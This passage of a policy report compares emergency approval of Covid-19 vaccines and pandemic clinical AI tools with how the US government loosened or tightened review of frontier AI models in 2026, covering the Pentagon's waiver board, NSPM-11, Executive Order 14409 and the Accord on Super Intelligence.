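An EUA lowered willingness in both surveys, but by much less than weak efficacy did. The second team suspects that the effect grew because the Trump administration was promising a very rapid rollout. The drop was largest, at 11 points, among people who considered vaccines extremely safe. An emergency label may therefore deter some of the most dependable supporters of vaccination, while committed opponents have already decided against it.

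These surveys asked people to compare an EUA with full approval as if both were available, but in December 2020 the alternative to a vaccine with an EUA was no vaccine for several months. In the later survey, respondents accepted 58% of the vaccines they saw, so a loss of 7 points means that roughly one in nine people who would have accepted a fully approved vaccine refused one with an EUA. If the same share had refused in reality, and those people faced average risks, about 30,000 more people would have died over the ten months, which is a third of the smallest figure for a four-month delay.

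### Political involvement

Political timing seems to have mattered at least as much as the legal route. The University of Washington's *Timing of COVID-19 Vaccine Approval and Endorsement by Public Figures* (2021) summarizes two survey experiments by Bokemper and colleagues. Intention to get the vaccine was 14% lower when people read that approval had come a week before the 2020 presidential election than when they read that it had come a week after. Again, people with high confidence in vaccines reacted most strongly.

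The experiment is relevant to the dispute over the FDA's two-month rule. If its results are even roughly right, rushing a decision in October could have done more harm by leading people to refuse the vaccine than good by making it available sooner.

In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested how several people's endorsements affected intent to get a vaccine among 14,946 adults in October 2020. Trump's endorsement lowered the share who intended to get one by 9 percentage points overall and split people by party. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points. By April 2021, endorsements from Presidents Obama and Biden also lowered intent among people who remained unvaccinated, including Democrats.

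Trump could persuade some of his own voters to accept the vaccine. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, 24% of those who watched a video of him endorsing it said they would refuse it, compared with 35% of those who saw no video. A video of Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, made almost no difference. The groups were small, and the effect of Trump's video only just reached statistical significance.

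*The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift*, a panel study of 11,017 people, found that intentions to be vaccinated in five swing states were lowest in September and October 2020. The dispute over the FDA's guidance was at its height then, but no vaccine had yet been shown to work, so the low point cannot be attributed to politics alone.

### Uptake after full approval

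The FDA's full approval of Pfizer's vaccine on 23 August 2021 was a test of these surveys. Beforehand, 3 in 10 unvaccinated adults had told the Kaiser Family Foundation that full approval would make them more inclined to get a vaccine, according to ContagionLive's *Did Full FDA Approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech Vaccine Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations*.

Few of them acted on it. In *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, Bailey and Wilson (2022) used earlier American trends and British vaccination figures to predict how many doses Americans would have received without the approval, then compared that with the number they actually received up to early September.

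| Doses after approval | Predicted without approval | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doses | 7.4 million | 6.2 million | −16% |
| Doses that completed a course | 3.4 million | 6.1 million | +77% |
| All doses | 9.8 million | 13.2 million | +36% |

Total vaccination rose because people finished a course they had already begun, while fewer people than predicted started one. Bailey and Wilson suggest that approval may have reassured some who had misgivings after their first dose, and that others may have put off a different company's vaccine to reconsider Pfizer's. Timing may also explain the second doses. They were due three or four weeks after the first, so their number depended partly on how many people had started in late July and early August, before the approval.

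In *COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake and Intentions Following US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, Scherer, Parker and colleagues (2022) asked unvaccinated adults how the approval affected their plans. Many were still hesitant, and Drug Topics' *COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that the approval produced no spike in vaccination. By August 2021, however, most of the people who were easiest to reassure had already been vaccinated, so the result is weak evidence of how many more would have come forward in December 2020 for a fully approved vaccine. Bailey and Wilson also stopped counting just before President Biden announced vaccine mandates on 9 September, so they would have missed any effect that full approval had by making mandates easier to defend.

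## AI tools put into use during the pandemic

Hospitals began using AI software on Covid-19 patients within weeks of the first outbreaks, and some of it was allowed under the same emergency law as the vaccines. This is the only case in which AI itself was allowed under emergency medical rules. The software had far less evidence behind it than the vaccines did.

### What hospitals used

*Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19* (Mann, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest count. The team, based mainly at the research institute RAND, interviewed nine people from across health care. In December 2021 it searched research databases, news archives, a trial registry and FDA documents, then read 634 documents in full. It counted a tool only if someone had documented its use in the care of individual patients; a plan or government approval was not enough.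 The team defined AI broadly enough to include logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern machine learning.

They found 66 tools.

| Type | Number | What the tools did |
|---|---|---|
| Lung evaluation | 20 | Assessed X-rays or CT scans for pneumonia and other damage |
| Symptom checkers | 12 | Asked people about their symptoms and advised them on care |
| Patient deterioration | 9 | Warned staff that a patient might be getting worse |
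| Infection likelihood | 8 | Estimated whether someone had the virus |
| Disease severity | 5 | Estimated who would become severely ill |
| Other | 12 | Positioned patients for scans, predicted response to treatment, and so on |

At least 43 of the tools were in use by the end of June 2020, 27 of them by the end of March. Hospitals could move this quickly partly because about half the tools already existed. Seventeen needed no changes, and developers adapted another 17 from earlier products.

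A few of the 66 tools reached many patients. Hospitals used three of the Chinese tools more than 100,000 times each. Britain's National Health Service used one severity model nationwide, and American transplant officials used another model in every decision about who should receive a lung. But most of the 66 had limited or unknown use, and Mann and colleagues found no sign that the pandemic caused a major surge in medical AI.

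Doctors used one tool to predict which patients would respond to hydroxychloroquine. The drug turned out not to help, so even a well-built model could have done little for these patients.

### How the tools got past the FDA

Emergency authorization was a fairly minor route to market for the 66 tools. By December 2021, four had an EUA and another 11 had ordinary 510(k) clearance, for which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. One more had come through the FDA's process for new kinds of device.

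American hospitals and patients used 31 of the tools. Only 16 tools had any of these permissions, so at least 15 of the 31 had none. Some may not have needed one, because not all health software legally counts as a medical device.

The FDA also issued blanket guidance that let companies expand the use of some software without review. Mann and colleagues identified one new tool released this way, a program that uses chest X-rays to check the position of a breathing tube. In such guidance, the agency says it will not enforce a requirement against a whole class of products. Because it does not judge each product, it publishes no letter setting out the evidence for that product and the conditions on its use. The FDA waived review in the same way for the antibody tests sold from March 2020. A doctor could still look at the same X-ray, so the program's mistakes were easier to catch than a wrong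 antibody result.

### The evidence behind the tools

Mann and colleagues found 90 studies, which covered 42 of the tools. For the other 24 they found no public evidence at all.

| Who carried out the study | Favourable | Neutral | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors tied to the developer (60 studies) | 59 | 1 neutral or opposed | |
| Independent authors (30 studies) | 14 | 7 | 9 |

Developers' studies favoured the tool 98% of the time and independent studies 47% of the time. The gap does not prove that developers distorted their results, because the two groups studied different sets of tools and independent researchers may have picked the ones they doubted. But developers can also choose which results to publish, so a hospital that read only their studies would have learned very little about which tools to avoid. Only 10 of the 66 tools had support from an independent, peer-reviewed study.

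The gaps in public evaluation were worst for tools whose mistakes could be dangerous. Hospitals use deterioration tools to decide when a patient needs more intensive care, but six of the nine had no public evaluation that the team could find. Six of the nine had clearance or authorization from the FDA, so at least three had the agency's permission without a public evaluation. The FDA may have seen confidential data on these tools that was unavailable to the doctors using them.

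Of the 90 studies, 73 measured how accurate a tool's output was, and only 18 of those collected data on patients while the tool was being tested. Even an accurate warning doesn't help a patient if the doctor already knew about the problem or if no treatment would help. Only one study measured patients' health, by comparing death rates before and after a hospital started using the tool. That method is weak in a pandemic because treatments and the mix of patients change from month to month. There were no randomized trials of any tool's effect on health.

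The review relied on public documents, so it probably missed tools whose owners published nothing and many tools used outside English-speaking countries. It did not grade the quality of the studies or assess whether the tools helped or harmed patients overall. It covered the decisions of only one regulator, the FDA. Later studies may have filled some of the gaps.

### Flaws in the published models

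Researchers proposed many more models than hospitals used. Two early reviews, by Wynants and colleagues in 2020 and by Roberts and colleagues in 2021, covered hundreds of new models for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its course. The second concentrated on chest X-rays and CT scans. According to Mann and colleagues, both reviews found every model flawed and recommended that doctors use none of them. Most of the 66 tools in clinical use do not appear in these reviews, so the findings do not necessarily apply to them.

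*Artificial Intelligence Applications for COVID-19 in Intensive Care and Emergency Settings* (Chee, Ong and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 predictive models published by October 2020 and rated all of them at high risk of bias.

All 11 were based on too few patients who had the outcome in question. A common rule is that simple models need at least 20 such patients for each variable, and complex models may need 200. With fewer, a model tends to learn coincidences in its data. Many studies also mishandled patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Some of them would later have needed intensive care, so counting them as not needing it trains the model on incorrect outcomes.

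Weak testing could hide these faults. The only diagnostic model that researchers tested on outside data had an accuracy of 60.5%. Two groups that tested their diagnostic models by repeatedly splitting a single dataset reported accuracy of 82% to 98%. These were different models, so the testing method may not explain the whole difference. One Chinese model, trained on 1,590 patients to predict critical illness, performed well in three other groups of patients, but Chee and colleagues concluded that no AI application for Covid-19 was ready for use in emergency or intensive care.

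The FDA had authorized two such systems for hospitals before that review's search ended.

### The AI devices that received EUAs

The FDA's list of miscellaneous device EUAs includes four AI products.

| Device | Company | Date on the list | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEWICU | CLEW Medical | 26 May 2020 | Predict breathing failure and unstable circulation in intensive care |
| COVIage | Dascena | 24 September 2020 | Predict the same problems in Covid-19 patients anywhere in the hospital |
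| COVID Plus Monitor | Tiger Tech | 19 March 2021 | Screen people without symptoms at places such as schools and airports |
| ELEFT | Anumana | 15 March 2023 | Screen for a heart that pumps too little blood with each beat |

These are not necessarily the four that Mann and colleagues counted, since the date given for ELEFT falls after their search.

COVIage uses a patient's age, sex and five routine measurements, such as heart rate and temperature. Dascena tested it on past records of Covid-19 patients from three hospitals that had not supplied the training data, according to FDA's *Emergency Use of the COVIage System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). The company also ran a study of 197 patients at five American hospitals, in which COVIage outperformed an older warning score, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool gains FDA emergency approval to help treat COVID-19 patients* reported.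 This was better-matched evidence than CLEWICU had. But the system calculates each patient's risk only once per hospital stay, and staff cannot rerun the calculation. The FDA warned that a result may become less relevant as the patient's condition changes.

Tiger Tech's device is an armband that shines light into the skin and measures the pulse for three to five minutes. A machine-learning model then looks for signs that the blood is clotting too easily, which is common in Covid-19 but also happens in sepsis and cancer, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*. In a hospital study, the armband flagged 98.6% of 69 infected people and wrongly flagged 5.5% of 398 others. A school study had perfect results but included only seven infected people, so it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 65%.

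The FDA required Tiger Tech to keep testing the armband after release. Within a year of first distribution, the company had to compare 100 consecutive red lights and 1,000 consecutive green lights with same-day laboratory tests, submitting the first results after six months. Such a study can measure how often the device is right in ordinary use, which adverse event reports cannot. The FDA's conditions for CLEWICU, set ten months earlier, included no such study.

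### CLEWICU from application to clearance

CLEWICU is a program that analyzes an intensive-care patient's records and warns staff of trouble in the next eight hours. It gives one warning for breathing failure that will require a tube and a ventilator, and another for unstable circulation that will require drugs to support blood pressure.

CLEW Medical, an Israeli company, had applied for ordinary clearance of the software on 18 March 2020, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. The EUA came 69 days after the application, and the clearance came 297 days after it, on 9 January 2021. The emergency route brought the software to hospitals about seven and a half months sooner.

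All the evidence came from existing patient records. The company developed its models on patients at two Massachusetts hospitals between 2006 and 2017, and tested them on patients at two WakeMed hospitals between December 2019 and March 2020. FDA's *Emergency Use of the CLEWICU System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a fact sheet for health workers, states that neither dataset included Covid-19 patients.

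| Warning | Share of real events it caught | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing failure | 53.7% | 4.7% |
| Unstable circulation | 56.9% | 18.5% |

The software missed nearly half of the cases of breathing failure, and about 20 of every 21 warnings were false. Correct warnings came a median of 3.9 hours before the failure. When a hospital could supply only 26 types of data instead of the full 80, the software caught only 25.9% of breathing failures, according to CLEW Medical's instructions for users, *CLEWICU* (2020).

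The software could still be useful despite these figures. Staff already watch intensive-care patients closely, so a false warning may require only a quick look at the patient, while a correct one gives them time to prepare. The FDA argued that the system would probably improve care by setting priorities and reducing false alarms. But the published tests did not compare it with the alarms hospitals already had, or with doctors' own judgement.

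Hospitals had to train their staff, in addition to the usual duties to inform patients, keep records and report adverse events. The company could not advertise the software as safe or effective, and needed the FDA's agreement before changing it. In return, the FDA waived its rules on quality systems, which govern how a company designs and checks its product. It also did not restrict the software to Covid-19 patients, because it thought hospitals could not manage such a restriction during the emergency.

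Reporting adverse events is a poor way to monitor this kind of product. If the software fails to warn of a breathing failure, the patient gets worse, as many Covid-19 patients did anyway, so nobody has an obvious reason to blame the software. Finding the problem would require comparing the predictions with what happened to each patient, and the FDA did not ask for that.

On 2 June, a week after the authorization, the company emailed the FDA to correct an error in its validation tests. The FDA approved new accuracy tables for the fact sheet and instructions on 30 June.

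The version that received ordinary clearance in January 2021 still predicted unstable circulation and could also identify patients at low risk. It no longer predicted breathing failure, the warning most closely tied to Covid-19. The public files include no explanation for the change. The new tests used WakeMed records up to June 2020, which probably included some Covid-19 patients. The software caught 60.6% of cases of unstable circulation, and 22.3% of its warnings were correct, according to a copy of the FDA's summary posted by Innolitics. These results are slightly better than those behind the EUA. The EUA, which covered the breathing-failure warning, was still on the FDA's list in November 2023.

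In November 2021 another company built on the clearance by citing CLEWICU as one of the existing devices that its own product resembled (FDA, *510(k) Summary K212219*, 2021). In January 2024 the FDA (2024) cleared a version of CLEWICU for critical care outside intensive-care units and agreed to a plan that lets CLEWICU's maker retrain its models without a new application. A retrained model must catch at least 60% of cases of unstable circulation, a requirement the 2020 emergency version would have failed. Normally, at least 10% of the retrained model's warnings must also be right. The maker must test the model on data from at least three sites in different regions.

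### Why the vaccines had large trials and the AI tools did not

The vaccines had to reach a published efficacy threshold in large trials before they received EUAs, but CLEWICU's authorization letter contains no minimum accuracy requirement, only the general "may be effective" standard.

Much of this difference existed before the pandemic. The ordinary clearance of CLEWICU also relied on past records, not on a trial of whether patients did better. For this device, the EUA lowered a standard that was already much less demanding than the one for vaccines.

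There are reasons to require less of such software than of a vaccine. A vaccine is given to healthy people and cannot be taken back, whereas a doctor can ignore a bad prediction. The FDA relied on doctors' ability to do so when it told them to treat each result as one piece of information among many. But its fact sheet for COVIage also listed overreliance as a risk, and a tired doctor in a crowded ward may be more likely to trust the software. The argument is weaker still for symptom checkers, which people used at home with no doctor present, and nine of those 12 had no public evidence.

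Mann and colleagues suggest that trials were missing partly because these tools affect health only through people's decisions, which makes their effect hard to isolate. The effect is also likely to be small. Suppose 25% of patients in a hospital die, and a warning system would reduce that to 23%. Researchers would need about 14,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they assigned whole wards instead of individuals.

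A trial of that size is large but possible. The RECOVERY trial of convalescent plasma had more than 10,000 patients, and the most popular Chinese imaging tools each had enough users for several such trials. Software is also easier to test in a trial than a drug is, because a hospital can switch it on in only some wards.

### Older and narrower systems

The pandemic tools were far less advanced than the frontier models of 2026. Twenty-six used neural networks, mostly to read medical images, and others used simpler statistical methods. Mann and colleagues could not find out what kind of AI 25 of the tools used. Only one used a large language model, GPT-3, which wrote explanations of the tool's analysis.

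The error rates of these tools are therefore almost no guide to how accurate a current model would be in a hospital. The tools were also easier to check because they were narrow. CLEWICU predicted two specific events, so anyone with the records could count how often it was right. A general-purpose model can answer questions and carry out tasks that no one listed beforehand, so a pair of percentages cannot summarize its performance. The record is more useful as evidence of how institutions behaved. Hospitals adopted software before anyone had tested it on the new disease, and almost two years into the pandemic there was still no randomized trial of whether any of it improved patients' health.

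## What governments did with AI review when they declared urgency

In 2020, hospitals could get AI tools through an emergency law written for medical products. No such law covers frontier models, so officials who saw an urgent need to act on them in 2026 had to rely on memoranda, contracts and voluntary agreements. The two best-documented cases are American. In January, the Pentagon set out to get new models to its forces with fewer delays. In May, by contrast, the White House considered checking new models before release because officials feared what hackers could do with one of them.

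### The Pentagon's "wartime approach"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. He called military AI a race and told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" (Department of War 2026). The strategy cites no declaration of emergency. It changed how officials were supposed to weigh risks without changing the law.

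Hegseth listed the "blockers" to remove, including security authorizations, testing and certification, and rules on contracting and hiring. The under secretary for research and engineering set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory" requirements, those Congress has not written into law. Much of the Pentagon's policy on safe AI is non-statutory. For example, its ethical principles for AI come from a 2020 memorandum by the then defense secretary, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on responsible AI in the department.

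The strategy also requires the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline will be a primary criterion for choosing suppliers, so a company that wants longer to test a model for military use could lose business. Thorough testing might still be possible if developers share models with military testers before release, much as the FDA reviewed vaccine data while it was still arriving. The strategy doesn't specify whether testers will get this early access. If they first see a model on release day, all their work must fit within the 30 days.

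Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to reliably do what people intend. The strategy does not define the word, and the sentence appears in a passage about measuring how quickly the department fields AI, so Hegseth may have used the word loosely. If he meant it in the researchers' sense, commanders would have to accept models that sometimes act against their intentions.

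Whether that is sensible depends on how the model is used. Misreading an instruction wastes a few minutes if the model is drafting a letter, but may get people killed if it is ranking targets. The strategy applies the same judgement to both uses and does not estimate either risk.

### The case for speed and the legal criticism

In a speech at SpaceX a few days later, Hegseth said that barriers such as testing and security authorization "are now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The argument resembles the one for a fast vaccine, because soldiers may die if an opponent fields better AI while a useful tool is still waiting for approval. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the board, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (Department of War, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure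 American Military AI Dominance*).

Even critics of the strategy agree that the old process was too slow. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that authorizing one system for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while developers update frontier models every few months. A model could therefore be obsolete before it was authorized. They call the removal of such barriers "long overdue", which carries some weight because Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

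Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, reports an objection from Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, that the board can waive requirements but the strategy mentions no compensating controls, meaning safeguards to replace the ones removed. Hegseth did not set terms for the board's waivers like those for the FDA's emergency authorizations, which require the agency to reach set conclusions, publish its reasons and arrange for reports of harm.

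Tillipman also criticizes the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put into the department's contracts for AI services. With that language in place, Tillipman writes, oversight "becomes something the government must justify adding", which affects the government's rights to audit a supplier and the supplier's duty to test. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the term to clash with commercial developers' safety guardrails and usage policies, and suggests that some developers may need a separate product for the military. A developer's usage policy is one of the few outside limits on what a customer does with a frontier model, so a contract that removes it takes away a check even if the board never meets.

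### What the Pentagon has waived since

No list of the board's waivers appears to be public, and Kane and Chaudhry do not name any in their account of its first seven months. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the board has waived safety tests, duplicate paperwork or very little.

There is clearer evidence that the Pentagon has lost people who could do the testing. In May 2025, well before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing of weapons to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later recovered in part. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025, and Kane and Chaudhry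 report that it has since dropped nearly 100.

The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the shortage. Since August 2025, the under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board has also been in charge of this work, and so supervises the people most likely to raise the obstacles the board is supposed to clear.

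If an agency cuts the staff who run a required test, the test may not happen even though nobody has waived it. In 2020 the FDA moved staff onto Covid-19 vaccines so that it could examine the data faster. The Pentagon, by contrast, cut its testers and then asked for faster decisions.

The department has not consistently moved as fast as it promised. It missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its seven priority AI projects. In a mid-2026 survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite, none of the department's decision-makers reported getting a security authorization in under six months. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, but it did not say when the models would be available (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)).

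Combat use grew regardless. During the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In its most recent public test, in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The system may have improved greatly since then, but nobody outside the programme can check. Kane and Chaudhry do not attribute any particular disaster to an untested model. An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, but they write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not a discrete AI error.

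Some of the acceleration may leave the standard unchanged. In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up security accreditation for companies that want to sell it software, and it plans to use frontier models in the testing (Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). If the tests stay as demanding, the Army will get the same evidence sooner. Kane and Chaudhry would go further and make provisional security accreditation the default for models that change often. But they insist on a separate check of whether a model does its job, because a system can be secure against intruders and still misidentify buildings.

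### A June memorandum with two aims

President Trump extended the push for speed to all national security agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires testing and evaluation, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for both.

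Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the memorandum. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that it drops the previous administration's requirement for several layers of review before deployment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes it as more careful than earlier Trump policy because it pairs adoption with guardrails. Both descriptions fit the text, which removes prior approvals and promises better tests. The tests are less certain because the memorandum provides no money for them. Kane and Chaudhry also write that it orders agencies to deploy new models within a month, but the public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's January strategy.

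One of the memorandum's guardrails requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Kane and Chaudhry trace this requirement to a dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits on using its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

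Agencies can make an exception to the rule on ending contracts for an uncooperative supplier, but only for up to a year, and they must report each exception to the White House within 30 days. Hegseth's strategy sets no time limit or reporting requirement for waivers of testing.

### Mythos and the comparison with drug approval

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had not released to the public, caused alarm because it reportedly had significant abilities in cyber warfare. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a split in the administration. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director saw a national security emergency. David Sacks, who had been the president's AI adviser until March, expected Chinese models to gain similar abilities within six months and wanted to strengthen American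 computer systems without constraining American companies.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which future models would be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The order would have introduced the first general pre-release approval for AI in the United States. Wiles reportedly played down the remark inside the administration, and officials had dropped the idea by the time they finished a draft.

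Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it that day, telling reporters that it "could have been a blocker" and that nothing should endanger the American lead over China. According to a Washington Post report that Görgen cites, Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had each spoken to the president since the previous evening. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build frontier models. The timing suggests that these conversations influenced the postponement, though Trump did not mention them.

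The draft was milder than Trump's description of it. It already made participation voluntary and specified that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing. On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

| | Hassett's remark, 6 May | Draft, 21 May | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
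| **Must a model be proven safe before release?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Must companies take part?** | Implied | No | No |
| **Government access before release to partners** | Not specified | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| **Mandatory licensing** | Implied | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The signed order allows the government 30 days to test a model before it goes to selected "trusted partners", down from 90 days in the draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, while PBS reported that 30 days was less than some in the industry had expected. Testers may have more time before the public gets the model, because the 30-day limit applies to its release to partners.

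None of the three review periods came with a public explanation of how long the tests take. When the FDA asked for two months of follow-up on Covid-19 vaccines, its scientists could explain that most plausible harms begin within six weeks. A reason like that lets outsiders judge whether a shorter period would miss something. If no reason is given, the length of the review depends mainly on bargaining.

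Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, uses classified tests of advanced cyber abilities to decide which models are "covered". Görgen objects that this puts spies in the place of a civilian regulator, whose rules and findings would normally be public. The secrecy has a reasonable basis, since publishing the tests could help hackers and let developers train their models to pass. But it also prevents users from learning what the NSA found.

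### A framework out of public view

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). They finished in August, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. That month, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were confidential. The text was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know by then, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops a company from sharing a model with foreign governments.

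Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. In June the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already had (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). That month's export control on one of Anthropic's systems showed developers that the government had other ways to apply pressure. Companies that hope for federal contracts have another reason to agree.

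Still, a licence comes with a standard that an applicant can meet and a decision that a court can usually review, and the framework offers the public neither. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

The FDA posted its two-month vaccine standard online in 2020, so anyone could see whether a decision met it. If officials relaxed the AI framework in a crisis, by testing for 10 days instead of 30 or skipping a category of tests, outsiders would not know.

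### The September Accord and the December discoveries

On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House set deadlines under the Accord, saying that six companies would hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

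The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. That need not be a problem if they spend January learning how each company works. The Accord adds a new layer of review on a schedule that would be fast for ordinary regulation, but no law requires the companies to meet the dates.

Two days after the White House set those deadlines, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the government first and were withholding their methods, and that the public faced no immediate threat. The NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

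The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, though they said they had restricted access to the findings. If the report is right, the government responded to one of the most serious AI discoveries so far with a request. The June order would not have helped much, since it concerns access to a model before its release, and these models made their discoveries while their developers were still testing them.

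### Emergency planning in China and Europe

China's national emergency response plan, which its cabinet revised in early 2025, includes AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. That April, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that the country needed systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

Unlike the United States, China requires a check before some AI products reach the public. Under rules from 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Much of this process concerns political content, so it is only partly a safety review, but it is still a requirement that the government could shorten or waive in an emergency. The rules do not cover organizations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so an agency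 that wanted a model for its own staff in a crisis might not need an exemption.

These plans describe how officials should respond when AI causes harm, so they give little indication of whether officials would keep the security assessment if they badly wanted a new system.

Europe has the most explicit emergency exemption, Article 46 of the AI Act, but providers will have almost no duties to seek exemption from until the postponed ones begin in December 2027.

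### Whether urgency loosened or tightened review

In the American cases, officials appear to have loosened review when they wanted AI as a tool and asked for more review when they saw it as a threat.

| Case in 2026 | How officials saw AI | Effect on review | Legal force | Unpublished part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon strategy, January | Tool | Waivers and a 30-day target | Binds the department | Waivers |
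| NSPM-11, June | Tool | Fewer barriers, new testing methods | Binds national security agencies | Classified annex |
| Executive Order 14409, June | Mainly a threat | New government tests | Voluntary for companies | Framework and tests |
| Accord, September | Source of risk | Safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary | Audit standards, not yet due |
| Cryptography findings, December | Threat | Reported request to pause research | Request | Methods and affected algorithms |

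The pattern holds reasonably well, but the same model can be both a threat and a defence. Executive Order 14409 sets up tests for models that are good at hacking and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models for defence. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Mythos in May, while the administration was trying to ban the model's maker from government work. An agency that is eager to use a model may review it less strictly than others would.

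Alarm over Mythos led to the review in the June order, but it conflicted with pressure to keep up with China. Trump postponed the order because of the race with China, the same reason Hegseth gave for speed at the Pentagon. The resulting review was new, but it had a shorter window and was not mandatory.

Governments can also loosen AI review without declaring urgency. The Department of Homeland Security's directive of September 2026, which lets its AI chief grant waivers even for prohibited uses, is not tied to an emergency. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told FedScoop that any competent official could put together a justification for such a waiver. The directive also weakened the privacy officer's role, from ensuring that AI does not erode privacy protections to ensuring that it complies with them. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office also came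 months before Hegseth invoked a wartime approach.

This administration favoured lighter rules for AI before any of these events, so it might have loosened them anyway. Nearly all the evidence comes from one government in one year, which is too little to separate the effect of urgency from that of politics. The tightening is more informative because it went against the administration's promise to remove constraints on AI developers. The administration created a testing scheme within a month of Hassett's remark, most likely out of fear of a specific model.

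### What a crisis can shorten when no review is required

For the Covid-19 vaccines, the government could speed up review within a well-understood licensing system. American officials in 2026 had no equivalent for frontier models, so declaring urgency could affect review in only a few ways. The government could shorten a voluntary test, as it did when it cut the proposed access period from 90 days to 30. It could waive its own purchasing rules, which is the purpose of the Barrier Removal Board. Or it could prevent a new requirement, as happened with the idea of proving models safe before release.

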